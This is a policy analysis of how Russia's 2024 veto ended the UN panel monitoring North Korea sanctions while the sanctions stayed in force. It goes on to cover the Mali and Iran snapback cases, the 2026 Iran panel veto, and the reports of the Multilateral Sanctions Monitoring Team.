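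The loss of authority would matter less in Russia or North Korea, which granted the panel little authority anyway, than in a country with no strong view on the sanctions. A port official there might answer a letter from the UN but ignore one from a private organisation. Conflict Armament Research, an outside group, has persuaded manufacturers to trace components, but it could examine the Kharkiv missile only because Ukraine gave it access.

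An outside body would also give up the one advantage of the consensus rule. When Russian and Chinese experts signed a finding, their governments could not easily call it a Western invention. But three experts from countries that supported Ukraine produced the Kharkiv report within weeks, and Russia could dismiss it by listing their nationalities. Penton-Voak expected a new body to earn a reputation for independence fairly quickly if its reports were accurate. That seems plausible for banks and insurers, which mainly need to know whether a name or ship number is right, but much less plausible for governments that had already rejected the Kharkiv evidence.

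## The 2024 vote that ended the North Korea panel

At the start of the 2024 negotiations, Russia offered to keep the North Korea panel for another year on the condition that the sanctions themselves expire every year unless the Council renewed them. The United States would not accept that, and a month of bargaining failed to produce a text that both could support.

In March 2023 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2680, which extended the panel's mandate to 30 April 2024. According to the United Nations summary, members said they intended to decide on a further extension by 22 March 2024.

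### Five drafts and a postponed vote

The United States was the Council's "penholder" on North Korea, which means it wrote the draft resolutions and led the negotiations over them. It sent its first draft to all members on 26 February, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Members discussed it on 1 March, received a second draft on 5 March and met again on 7 March.

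After a third meeting on 14 March, the Americans circulated a third draft and put it "under silence", meaning it would count as agreed unless someone objected by a deadline. China and Russia objected. The Americans negotiated with each of them separately and put a fourth draft under silence until 21 March, but both objected again.

The Americans then put a fifth draft "in blue", the UN's term for a text that is ready for a vote, and scheduled the vote for 22 March. They postponed it shortly before the meeting to allow more time for talks. The talks did not change the text, and members voted on it on 28 March.

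| Proposal | Who wanted it | What the final draft said |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions expire unless the Council renews them every year | Russia | No expiry, but the Council is "prepared to review" the sanctions by 30 April 2025 |
| The panel stops writing a midterm report | China | The panel still writes it, but confidentially, and briefs all UN members orally |
| The committee must endorse a report before the Council receives it | China | Nothing |
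| The committee reports to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90 | China | Accepted |
| The panel may report on single incidents that might break the sanctions | South Korea | The Council encourages the panel to keep the committee "informed" of breaches |

China's endorsement proposal would have changed the panel's daily work the most. Committee members could already block a report's publication, and the proposal would also have let any one of them keep a report from the Council. Most other members opposed it.

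The smaller concession, on the midterm report, would still have left the public with one report a year instead of two. Governments outside the Council would have heard the midterm findings but received no text to pass to their customs officers. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) describe this as a concession to Beijing, which disliked reports of Chinese companies and officials breaking the sanctions, in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, a Crisis Group analysis. The 120-day cycle would have cut the committee's regular reports to the Council from about four a year to three.

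Some of the experts had questioned whether the panel had the authority to write separate reports about North Korean missile launches, so South Korea proposed that the Council confirm that it did. Other members thought this was already clear, so the Americans only encouraged such reports in their draft. After China and Russia objected to that too, the Americans removed the mention of separate reports. The question of the panel's authority came up again in April over the three experts' report on the Kharkiv missile.

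In the final wording on the sanctions themselves, from the vetoed draft (UN Security Council, *United States of America*, 2024), the Council is prepared to review whether the measures are still appropriate and might strengthen, modify, suspend or lift them depending on North Korea's compliance. If members had then reached no agreement by 30 April 2025, the sanctions would have stayed as they were. Under Russia's proposal they would have ended in that case, so Russia could have ended them alone by vetoing their renewal.

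Malta told the Council that most members had favoured a "technical rollover", an extension with no other changes. The Americans had therefore offered more than most of the Council wanted, hoping to win over China and Russia.

### The vote and China's abstention

The meeting on 28 March began with a procedural vote on the agenda, which Russia requested and lost. Thirteen members then voted for the draft, four more than the required nine, but Russia vetoed it. China abstained. Lederer (2024) reports in *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea nuclear* that Russia had never before tried to block the panel's work.

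The United States, Japan and South Korea had hoped that China would persuade Russia not to use its veto or, failing that, wanted at least to leave Russia isolated. Chinese officials had expected a difficult renewal, but according to Green and colleagues, Russia's demand for an expiry date seems to have surprised them. The officials said they lacked the leverage to stop Russia.

That may be true, but China did not publicly try. Its representative told the Council that "sanctions should not be set in stone or be indefinite" and asked members to consider Russia's proposal. He said the sanctions had increased tensions and harmed ordinary North Koreans without bringing the country closer to giving up its nuclear weapons. China also asked members to look again at the draft resolution on easing the sanctions that it had circulated in October 2021.

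China's abstention did not affect the outcome, but it let China avoid blame for closing the panel without having to defend it. In April Zhao Leji, the chairman of China's parliament, went to Pyongyang for the first meeting at that level in about five years. Some observers took the visit as a sign that Beijing was unhappy about how close Russia and North Korea had become. But Chinese diplomats in New York did not try to get Russia's veto reversed, and they opposed the alternatives outside the Council.

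### Russia's argument about the sanctions

The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused the panel of bias and also objected to the sanctions themselves. He said they had failed, were a heavy burden on North Korea's population and had no end date. He concluded that extending the panel made sense only if the Council also agreed to review the sanctions every year.

Considerable evidence supports the first premise. North Korea tested more than 30 ballistic missiles in 2023, and more than 100 after Kim Jong Un set out his military goals in January 2021. Davenport reported that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that the sanctions had "hampered" the country. South Korean officials also think the sanctions slowed the weapons programmes and gave South Korea time to build up its defences. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe how many missiles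 North Korea would have built without sanctions.

Russia and China had also helped the sanctions fail. According to 38 North, North Korean tankers made 87 oil deliveries in the first nine months of 2023 and probably brought in two or three times the amount allowed for the whole year. Fifty-five states asked for action, but Russia and China blocked it. The sanctions might have done more if both countries had enforced them, so the sanctions' failure is weak evidence that the Council should drop them.

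Nebenzia's second premise, about the burden on the population, is harder to assess. Eight days before the vote, the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Pascale Baeriswyl, explained how aid organisations could get exemptions. According to the 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024), the committee had approved 99 humanitarian requests since 2018, the vast majority of those it received, and could decide urgent ones in two working days. A separate resolution of December 2022 had exempted humanitarian work from asset freezes under all UN sanctions. South Korea said that Pyongyang had turned down offers of aid. North Korea had also not let the UN's international staff return, although it had partly reopened its border in August 2023.

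These replies deal with aid, but Russia also complained about trade. It pointed to the ban on textile exports and to restrictions on imports of fertiliser and farm machinery, according to USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*, an interview with George Lopez, who served on the panel twice. An exemption for a medical charity does not replace the wages lost when a textile factory closes. Lopez said that the panel's evidence often contradicted Russia's claim of a humanitarian disaster, but also that the panel's work had led to new exemptions. Closing the panel did not lift any restriction, and the Council lost a source of information about the harm that Russia was worried about.

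The third premise is partly right. The North Korea sanctions have no expiry date, but Nebenzia also said that the resolutions contained no provisions for changing the sanctions. China's representative contradicted this at the same meeting when he asked the Council to use the "reversal clause", which allows it to ease them. Russia's real difficulty was that easing the sanctions would require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

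Even if all three premises were true, Nebenzia's conclusion would not follow. A yearly review would need up-to-date evidence on who was breaking the sanctions and whom the sanctions were hurting, and the panel collected much of it. If the Council never reviewed the sanctions, governments would still have to apply them and need to know how smugglers evaded them. Malta similarly said that members should keep any debate about the sanctions separate from the panel's renewal.

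Linking the panel's renewal to an easing of the sanctions makes much more sense as bargaining. Russia could not force the Council to ease them, but the other members needed its consent every March to keep the panel.

Russia was also vague afterwards about what it had wanted. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia had sought a compromise under which the Council would review the sanctions within set time limits, but Washington had responded with "hostility" (Faulconbridge 2024, *After veto, Russia says big powers need to stop strangling North Korea*). Nebenzia's deputy, Dmitry Polyansky, said Russia would have extended the panel if the draft had called for "a comprehensive review of sanctions" in a year.

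The American draft already offered something close to that. If Russia wanted only a review, the two sides were arguing over whether the Council should be "prepared" to hold one or should promise to. But Security Council Report describes Russia's proposal as one that would have let the sanctions expire, and South Korea's ambassador told the Council that Russia wanted this. If so, there was little room for a deal, because the United States was not going to let Russia end the sanctions alone.

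### Was Russia protecting its arms purchases?

Western governments did not believe that Russia had vetoed the draft to get a review. *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024) reports that the US State Department accused Russia of acting out of self-interest to hide the panel's reporting on Russia's "collusion" with Pyongyang. The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain made the same accusation in their *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024). South Korea's ambassador said the veto was "almost comparable to destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The Kremlin has dismissed the claim that it used North Korean missiles in Ukraine, and Polyansky said that these "unfounded insinuations" had only convinced Russia that it was right to close the panel.

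CSIS explained the veto somewhat differently, as part of what Russia gave North Korea in return for ammunition. If Russia closed the panel in exchange for ammunition, and not only to hide its own purchases, it might have done so even if the experts had never mentioned Russia. Lopez suggested a third motive. Since the West imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, Russia has attacked UN sanctions in general as a tool of Western control, and it had already used its veto to end the panel on Mali.

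Russia and China had been trying to ease the sanctions since 2019, well before the arms shipments that the panel examined, which suggests that Russia did not simply make up its complaint in 2024. In May 2022 they vetoed an American draft resolution that would have added sanctions after a series of long-range missile tests. The complaint also had some support among Russian specialists. Georgy Toloraya, a former Russian diplomat who had served on the panel, later said that Russia had been wrong to endorse such wide sanctions (NK News, *Russia was wrong to endorse wide-ranging North Korea sanctions*). He thought they should focus on nuclear weapons.

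But Russia had held these views for years and still voted to renew the panel every March, including in 2022, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023. So neither its dislike of the sanctions nor the war can by itself explain why Russia changed its vote in 2024.

Since the last renewal, the panel had begun to investigate arms shipments from North Korea to Russia, and Russia had vetoed the Mali panel in August 2023. Lopez says the dispute began in the spring of 2023, when a panel report angered Russia by briefly mentioning rail traffic between Russia and North Korea, printing a photograph of it and linking it to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The arms investigation probably mattered more than the earlier report, since Russia voted for the panel that spring and the later reports made a far more serious allegation.

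Russia's proposal for yearly expiry is consistent with a cover-up, even though the panel would have had another year to investigate Russia's arms purchases if the Americans had accepted it. Green and colleagues write that the proposal "appeared designed to fail", because the United States was bound to refuse it. If the United States had unexpectedly agreed, Russia could have ended the arms embargo a year later and then bought North Korean shells without breaking any UN sanctions. The American representative, Robert Wood, called the proposal an ultimatum whose two possible outcomes would both have suited Russia.

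Asked why Russia had used its veto, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that "this position is more in line with our interests" and that Russia disagreed with the "modalities" in the resolution, according to TASS's *Vetoing UNSC resolution on North Korea sanctions in Russia’s interests*. He did not say which interests he meant, so his answer is consistent with every explanation of the veto.

The United States, South Korea and private researchers had already published evidence of the arms trade, so the veto also could not keep it secret. But the veto could prevent a formal finding by a UN panel with a Russian member, and Russia would have had much more trouble dismissing that than an American press release. This gave Russia a good reason to want the panel closed, although it does not prove that Russia acted for that reason.

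Nobody outside the Russian government knows what it discussed before the vote, or whether North Korea asked for the veto. It is also unclear whether Russia would have let a plain extension pass, because the United States never put one to a vote. Many diplomats concluded afterwards that Moscow had intended to veto all along. They may be right, but Council members kept hoping for a deal until the last days, and negotiators who failed to get one have some motive to believe that nobody could have.

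On this evidence, Russia probably wanted to loosen the sanctions, but the arms investigation best explains why it became willing to close the panel over that issue.

### The last month

The panel still had almost five weeks left after the veto, enough time for the Council to vote again. Diplomats did not expect another vote, according to a Reuters analysis that the Taipei Times (2024) published on 2 April.

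The UN General Assembly debated the veto on 11 April. Under a rule it adopted in 2022, the Assembly meets after every veto, but it cannot overturn one. Nebenzia told the Assembly that "the indefinite maintenance of draconian measures is doomed to fail" and announced that Russia would propose its own resolution to extend the panel for a year. North Korea's ambassador, Kim Song, said that many countries had nuclear weapons but only his faced sanctions for them. South Korea warned that the veto could weaken other UN sanctions, and Wood said that Russia was already threatening to end more mandates (UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*).

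Russia sent its draft to Council members the next day. According to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024), Nebenzia had promised the draft would extend the panel for one year and declare it imperative for the Council to decide on "updating the parameters" of the sanctions. China hoped members would work on the draft constructively. This declaration would have left the sanctions in force until the Council agreed on a change, so it may have been a softer demand than automatic expiry. But members who voted for it would have committed themselves to changing the sanctions before anyone had said how.

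The proposal found little support. On 17 April, during a visit to Seoul, Thomas-Greenfield said she did not expect Russia to agree to any other way of monitoring the sanctions. Russia's draft may have been a serious offer to keep the panel in return for a promise on sanctions, or Russia may have wanted something to point to when other governments blamed it for closing the panel. Russia seems to have paused the talks on 30 April, the day the mandate ran out.

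By then the United States was looking for a substitute. Thomas-Greenfield said it was working on something in the General Assembly, pressing the Secretary-General's office to act and considering options outside the UN. The Assembly, where no country has a veto, could have set up a body to do much of the panel's work. That body could have reported to the Secretary-General, who could have passed its reports to the 1718 Committee.

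Article 12 of the UN Charter was a legal obstacle to this plan, because it bars the Assembly from making "any recommendation" on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. But the Assembly had often worked on matters before the Council, and in a 2004 opinion the International Court of Justice had accepted this sort of practice as consistent with Article 12. In December 2016, for example, the Assembly set up a body to help investigate serious crimes in Syria, after Russia and China had vetoed a resolution to refer the conflict to the International Criminal Court.

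Finding enough votes was probably the larger problem. Even Japan and South Korea, which had strong reason to want a new monitor, doubted that a strong majority would support one. Many governments saw North Korea as a distant problem and did not want to quarrel with China and Russia over it. Some Council members also worried about the precedent, and China warned that an Assembly body would intrude on the Council's powers.

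The list of countries that publicly regretted the panel's closure suggests that Japan and South Korea were right to be cautious. Fifty states and the European Union signed the *Joint Statement on the 1718 Committee Panel of Experts*, which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published. The 50 states are about a quarter of the UN's members, and none is African. Only nine of the 13 Council members that had voted to keep the panel signed, with Algeria, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone not signing.

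### What ended and what stayed in force

Legally, the panel ended because its mandate under resolution 2680 expired on 30 April 2024 and the Council, after Russia's veto, did not extend it. Nobody took over the experts' authority to write to governments and companies on the UN's behalf, and their unfinished investigations stopped, including those into the 58 cyberattacks and the arms shipments to Russia.

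The concessions in the American draft failed along with the extension. The committee kept reporting to the Council every 90 days instead of moving to the longer cycle China had won. Russia did not get a review date, and the sanctions remained open-ended.

All ten sanctions resolutions and the designations made under them stayed in force. It was still illegal for North Korea to export weapons and for Russia to buy them. Every UN member still had to freeze the assets of listed companies, turn away listed ships and report any refined oil it supplied to North Korea. Enforcement had always been up to governments, not the panel, but after April 2024 governments had less information to act on. 38 North went further and predicted that the sanctions would not be enforceable without the panel.

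The 1718 Committee also continued with the same powers. In theory, its chair could have taken over some of the panel's investigative work, but Russia or China could stop the committee from requesting information from a government or even inviting an outside expert to speak.

The Council could still bring the panel back by adopting a resolution that asks the Secretary-General to appoint new experts, but Russia could veto that resolution too.

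## Why monitoring can be ended while sanctions continue

The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they continue unless the Security Council votes to lift them. The panel had a fixed term and would lapse unless the Council renewed it. Russia could therefore end the panel alone in 2024 by vetoing its renewal, but it could not lift any of the sanctions alone.

The UN Charter has no rule on how a resolution ends. As Galbraith explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), a measure without an expiry clause normally stays in force until the Council passes another resolution to undo it, which any permanent member can veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article. It helps those who want to keep the existing measure. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used it to stop the Council from easing the sanctions on Iraq.

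### How the split comes about

The outcome for North Korea follows from the Council's voting rule:

1. Any permanent member can veto a resolution on a matter of substance.
2. If a draft fails, the Council's earlier decisions stand as written.
3. The earlier decisions set no end date for the sanctions. Lifting them takes a new resolution, so any permanent member can keep them in place.
4. The earlier decision on the panel did set an end date. Extending the mandate took a new resolution, so any permanent member could close the panel.
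5. If one permanent member insists on keeping the sanctions and another insists on ending the monitoring, both succeed. The sanctions stay and the panel goes.

A single veto can block a resolution to lift sanctions even if most members support it, just as one blocked the panel's renewal. If the other 14 members had voted to lift the sanctions, the United States could still have used its veto to keep them in place.

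A panel with a one-year term also has to pass this test again and again. Suppose that each of the five permanent members has only a 1% chance of vetoing each yearly renewal, and that they decide independently. The chance that a panel survives 14 renewals is then:

**0.99^(5 × 14) = 0.99^70 ≈ 0.49**

The panel would be slightly more likely to close than to survive, even though no member was likely to object at any given time. Real vetoes are less random because they depend on a member's interests, which can change, as Russia's did.

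The result depends on which parts of a regime have an end date:

| Sanctions | Monitoring body | If the Council adopts nothing | What one permanent member can do alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | End date | Sanctions continue, monitoring stops | Keep the sanctions, or stop the monitoring | North Korea |
| End date | End date | Both end | End both | Mali until 2023, Sudan |
| End date | No end date | Sanctions end, and the monitors have nothing left to investigate | End the sanctions, or keep the monitors | No current panel |
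| No end date | No end date | Both continue | Keep both | UN weapons inspectors for Iraq, 1999–2007 |

The Council has no fixed policy on end dates for sanctions. According to The Global Observatory's *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014), sanctions meant to manage a conflict usually last 12 to 18 months at a time, while those aimed at terrorism or the spread of weapons more often have no end date. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran are open-ended, so they could continue after monitoring ended.

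Sudan is a typical conflict case. In September 2025 the Council renewed the sanctions there until 12 September 2026 and the panel's mandate until October 2026, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). If a permanent member had vetoed the next renewal of the sanctions, they would have expired about a month before the panel's mandate, leaving the experts no new violations to monitor in that month.

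### Mali, where the sanctions ended too

In Mali, a Russian veto ended both the sanctions and the panel that monitored them. The Council had imposed travel bans and asset freezes in 2017 on people who obstructed a peace agreement, and it renewed them every year. On 30 August 2023 Russia vetoed a draft resolution by France and the United Arab Emirates that would have extended both. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, the same split as on North Korea seven months later. The sanctions expired on 31 August 2023.

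Russia had offered its own draft, which would have extended the Mali sanctions for one last year but closed the panel at once. This suggests that Russia objected more to the panel than to the sanctions. The other members could have kept the sanctions for another year on those terms, but none of them voted for the draft, and both the sanctions and the panel ended.

### How snapback was meant to get round the veto

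The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had to deal with the possibility that a veto would stop sanctions from being restored. They had agreed to lift the UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran broke the deal, restoring the sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

Snapback, the procedure in resolution 2231, reversed the default. A state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it adopted nothing, the old sanctions came back. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, because vetoing the resolution would restore the sanctions.

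Galbraith divides such a clause into three parts: who can trigger it, what they must believe or show, and how long it takes. Resolution 2231 set a very low bar on all three, since a single state could act on its own belief and get a result in a month. Galbraith considered this lawful, "though with little room to spare", and advised the Council to set a higher bar in most future cases. In 1993, Caron had proposed letting a large majority of the Council end a resolution, which would have taken the reverse veto away from the permanent members. Snapback instead gave each of them, and Germany, a new power to act alone.

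The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and Britain notified the Council on 28 August. On 19 September, a draft to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). China and Russia then proposed extending the deal's term by six months, to 18 April 2026 (UN Security Council, *China and Russian Federation*, 2025). That draft failed on 26 September, again with four votes in favour and nine against. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia were among the nine, so the opposition was not only Western.

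By the European count, the sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September, when it was still evening in New York. The time difference is probably why some governments give the date as 28 September. Six old resolutions came back into force, along with the committee for Iran (the 1737 Committee) and its panel.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

Russia and China say that none of this happened. Russia set out its reasoning at a Council meeting on 10 March 2026, in a statement that UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026) reproduces:

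- The three European states had broken the deal themselves. They had failed to deliver the economic benefits it promised Iran, and they kept up sanctions of their own after a deadline in October 2023. A state that breaks an agreement cannot use the remedies in it.
- The deal required a complaint to go through a dispute procedure in Vienna before it reached the Council, and the Europeans had never properly started that procedure.
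- Their notification was therefore void. Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, and the Council's role in the Iranian nuclear issue ended with it.

Russia also accused the UN Secretariat of acting illegally when it put the committee's website and sanctions list back online.

Britain replied that the Europeans had acted "in full accordance" with the resolution because Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments. It pointed to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for which it saw no credible civilian use. France said the procedure followed paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231 and that the Secretariat had accepted the result. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), these governments think only the parts of resolution 2231 that suspended the sanctions have expired.

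The wording favours the Europeans on Russia's first point. The clause refers to what the complaining state "believes" about non-performance, and it does not require that state to have kept its own commitments. Such a requirement would also make snapback nearly useless, since both sides of a failing deal usually accuse each other of breaking it. A state's own conduct can still matter. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, the same three European governments said it had lost that right by leaving the deal in 2018. The Europeans, unlike the United States, had stayed in the deal.

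The argument about the dispute procedure is stronger. Galbraith puts the procedure at 35 days unless the parties extend it, so a state starting a new dispute needed about 65 days, including the 30 days that follow a notification under resolution 2231. Counted from 28 August 2025, that would have run to 1 November, two weeks after snapback expired. The Europeans therefore had to rely on a complaint they had made under the nuclear deal in 2020, and Russia says procedural gaps kept that complaint from launching the procedure. In the Europeans' favour, the dispute procedure is in the deal, while the clause in resolution 2231 that restores the sanctions requires only a notification and 30 days without a new resolution.

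On balance the European reading is better, and the Secretariat and most Council members have adopted it. China's representative correctly objected in June 2026 that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on the snapback (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*), but the negotiators designed the procedure to work without one.

No court has automatic authority to settle the question. Galbraith quotes Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who asked in 1992 what limits the Council's powers have and which body, "if other than the Security Council", is competent to say.

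### The Iran panel that never had experts

Before the sanctions returned, on the eve of the first September vote, some analysts expected Russia and China to resist the committee's revival. They suggested that the two countries might challenge the appointment of experts and delay the choice of a chair (Security Council Report, 2025), and both later happened.

In its first eight months or so, the committee held no meetings, but it allowed all 13 requests it received to exempt money from the asset freeze. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee, but they did not block the request. They were less willing to accept anything that might lead to enforcement. Security Council Report says that the committee rejected a slate of eight experts and an American proposal to update the sanctions list, apparently because China and Russia opposed both. The two also blocked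 the committee's draft reports in March and June 2026.

The American representative argued in March that by objecting to a report, Russia and China had shown that the committee existed. This argument is not strong, because a state can oppose a body's work without accepting that the body is lawful. In June, Liberia suggested that the Secretary-General arrange temporary reporting by the Secretariat, but the Council would have had to request that too.

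Because snapback restored the old resolutions on the same terms as before, the Iran panel's mandate also had a time limit and now ran out on 26 September 2026. The sanctions and the committee had no time limit, so the panel could end while the sanctions continued, as had happened with North Korea.

On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on an American draft to extend the panel for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts "would have shined the light" on banned cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In March the United States had accused Russia of buying Iranian drones and missiles and of sending Iran attack helicopters.

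Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the draft had no legal basis and that Washington had chosen confrontation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that forcing the sanctions through would "undermine the unity and credibility of the Council" and obstruct diplomacy, as China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026) reported. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran that February, and China blamed the failure of talks on American attacks during earlier negotiations.

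Russia's arms trade with Iran gave it a practical reason to keep experts away, but voting to extend the experts' mandate would also have contradicted its legal position that the sanctions on Iran ended in 2025. Russia could not make this argument in 2024, because it accepted that the North Korea sanctions were in force.

The veto changed little because the panel had no members and its mandate would have expired nine days later without a vote. Afterwards the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would press for a committee chair and an updated sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia and China had also been blocking both.

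### Should sanctions and their monitors expire?

Iraq is the usual example in arguments for end dates. The sanctions there lasted more than a decade, and the reverse veto let one government decide when they could be eased. The legal scholar Lutz Oette put "Never again!" in the title of a 2002 article on the Iraq sanctions and the Council's later move away from open-ended ones. With an end date, supporters of sanctions must regularly show that the measures still serve a purpose. The Opinio Juris version of the 2014 article on termination argues that short cycles should be the default, but it would accept open-ended sanctions where listed people can get a fair, independent review.

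End dates may also help the Council reach agreement. Galbraith argues that a permanent member with doubts is more likely to accept a measure if it can later let the measure expire. North Korea is a poor example, since Russia and China voted for ten open-ended resolutions. But Russia's complaints in 2024 suggest that it regrets agreeing to sanctions with no end date, and it may refuse to do so again.

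The argument for open-ended sanctions is that a government building nuclear weapons can wait out a one-year measure or find one permanent member willing to end it. For this reason, the United States refused Russia's demand in 2024 for yearly renewal of the North Korea sanctions. A yearly vote also gives every permanent member something to bargain with, even if the sanctions are working well.

These arguments apply only partly to the monitors. A panel can become careless or biased, and a renewal vote gives the Council a chance to fix that. But a permanent member can also veto a panel's renewal because its findings are accurate. A body with no end date, on the other hand, can stay open long after its main work has stopped. The UN's weapons inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and never went back, but the Council did not close their commission until June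 2007.

One compromise would be to give panels longer terms. On the 1% assumption used above, a panel that faced four votes instead of 14 would have about an 82% chance of surviving instead of 49%, although a member with a lasting grievance would wait for the next vote. The Council could also make a panel's mandate last as long as the sanctions do, or adapt Caron's idea and let 12 votes renew a panel despite a veto. The 12-vote rule would have saved the North Korea panel, which got 13 votes, but not the Iran panel, which got 11. Each of these changes would need the consent of all five permanent members, and Russia and China now have little reason to give it.

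The Iran case also shows that reversing the default for sanctions alone may not be enough to protect monitoring. In 2015 Galbraith cited commentators who thought that snapback "looks snappy on paper" but might not be in practice, and noted that a state might hesitate to use it because of the political consequences. The Europeans did use it, and the sanctions returned automatically, but the committee still had to agree on experts, reports and new names, and the Council still had to agree on a chair. To protect monitoring as well, the negotiators would have had to settle those matters in advance, for example by letting the Secretary-General appoint the experts without the committee's approval.

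No procedure could have made Russia enforce sanctions that it says do not exist. A week before the veto, Nebenzia said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to the Emirati newspaper The National. Other governments have treated the asset freeze as binding by asking the committee for permission to release frozen money, although they have made only 13 such exemption requests.

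## Monitoring North Korea since the panel ended

For more than five months after the North Korea panel closed, no international body investigated breaches of the sanctions. On 16 October 2024, 11 governments announced that they would do the work themselves as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The UK government's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* lists them as South Korea, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

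Unlike the panel, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team consists of governments. They pool information, including intelligence, and publish it jointly. The team's steering committee first met in Washington on 19 February 2025. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025), the members planned to report on "successful enforcement efforts" as well as violations.

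The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has no UN mandate, so it cannot write to a port or a bank on the UN's behalf. But it does not depend on a yearly Security Council vote that Russia could veto, and no sanctions committee can hold up its reports.

### The three reports

The MSMT had published three reports by the end of October 2026.

| Published | Subject | Main estimates | Sources | Stated confidence |
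|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Military cooperation with Russia | Up to 9 million rounds of ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles sent to Russia in 2024 | Member governments, international organisations, private groups | No overall level |
| 22 October 2025 | Cyber theft and IT workers | At least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion from January to September 2025 | Member governments, companies, public information | High |
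| 16 September 2026 | Workers abroad | 35,600 to 101,280 workers, who earned the state $450 million to $800 million in 2025 | Member governments, public information | High |

*Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the MSMT's arms report, attributes most of its claims to an unnamed "MSMT participating state", so readers can't tell which claims came from the same government. Some claims are still easy to check. The members listed the registration numbers of Russian aircraft that carried missile cargo. They also reported that North Korea had sent more than 11,000 troops to Russia in late 2024, and both countries acknowledged the deployment in April 2025.

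The estimate of nine million rounds is less certain. The Open Source Centre used satellite images and other public data to estimate that Russian ships had delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds in the 20 months from August 2023 to March 2025, or 210,000 to 290,000 a month. The unnamed government's estimate covers less than a year and works out at about 780,000 a month, roughly three times as many. The Centre estimated only two calibres and the government included others, which may explain part of the gap.

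The cyber report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), counts only thefts that the members could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty", whereas the panel's last total covered 58 suspected attacks. Six companies contributed directly, including Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and the security firm Mandiant. The members also found that North Korea had sent teams of IT workers to at least eight countries and laundered money through at least 15 Chinese banks.

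38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* called the MSMT report one of the most detailed accounts of North Korean IT workers, but criticised it for treating them mainly as an arm of the hacking programme. Many of them do ordinary programming jobs under false names. 38 North also thought that the report described many laundering cases without showing how they were connected, so a bank regulator with few staff might not know which middlemen to pursue first.

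The labour report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), says that North Korean workers are in at least 17 countries, but nearly all of them are in China and Russia. The MSMT estimates that there are 20,000 to 70,000 in China, 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, and 600 to 1,280 in all the other countries combined. Most of the uncertainty in the worldwide total therefore comes from the estimate for China.

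The income estimate is harder to reconcile with the MSMT's figures for pay. If the highest estimates of income and worker numbers are both right, the North Korean state received about $7,900 per worker in 2025. But the MSMT estimates that a worker in Russia earns an average of $7,500 a year before the state takes its 80–90%, and that pay in China can be much lower. IT workers probably explain part of the difference, since some earn up to $10,000 a month. The MSMT expressed "high confidence" in the report's claims, but acknowledged that it could not verify everything in the news stories it used. That confidence seems reasonable for the claim that a large labour programme exists, but not for the programme's size, since the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest.

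### Advance notice to 35 countries

Before publishing the labour report, the MSMT contacted 35 governments, nearly all of those it planned to name, about North Korean workers in their countries. That is about twice the number of countries where the report says workers are now. Many of the others may be past host countries, which the report covers in an annex.

The MSMT printed a government's reply if it contained "new, substantive information" about the workers or described action the country had taken. As an incentive, it offered countries that could show they had investigated or sent workers home a chance to have those efforts highlighted in later MSMT releases or events.

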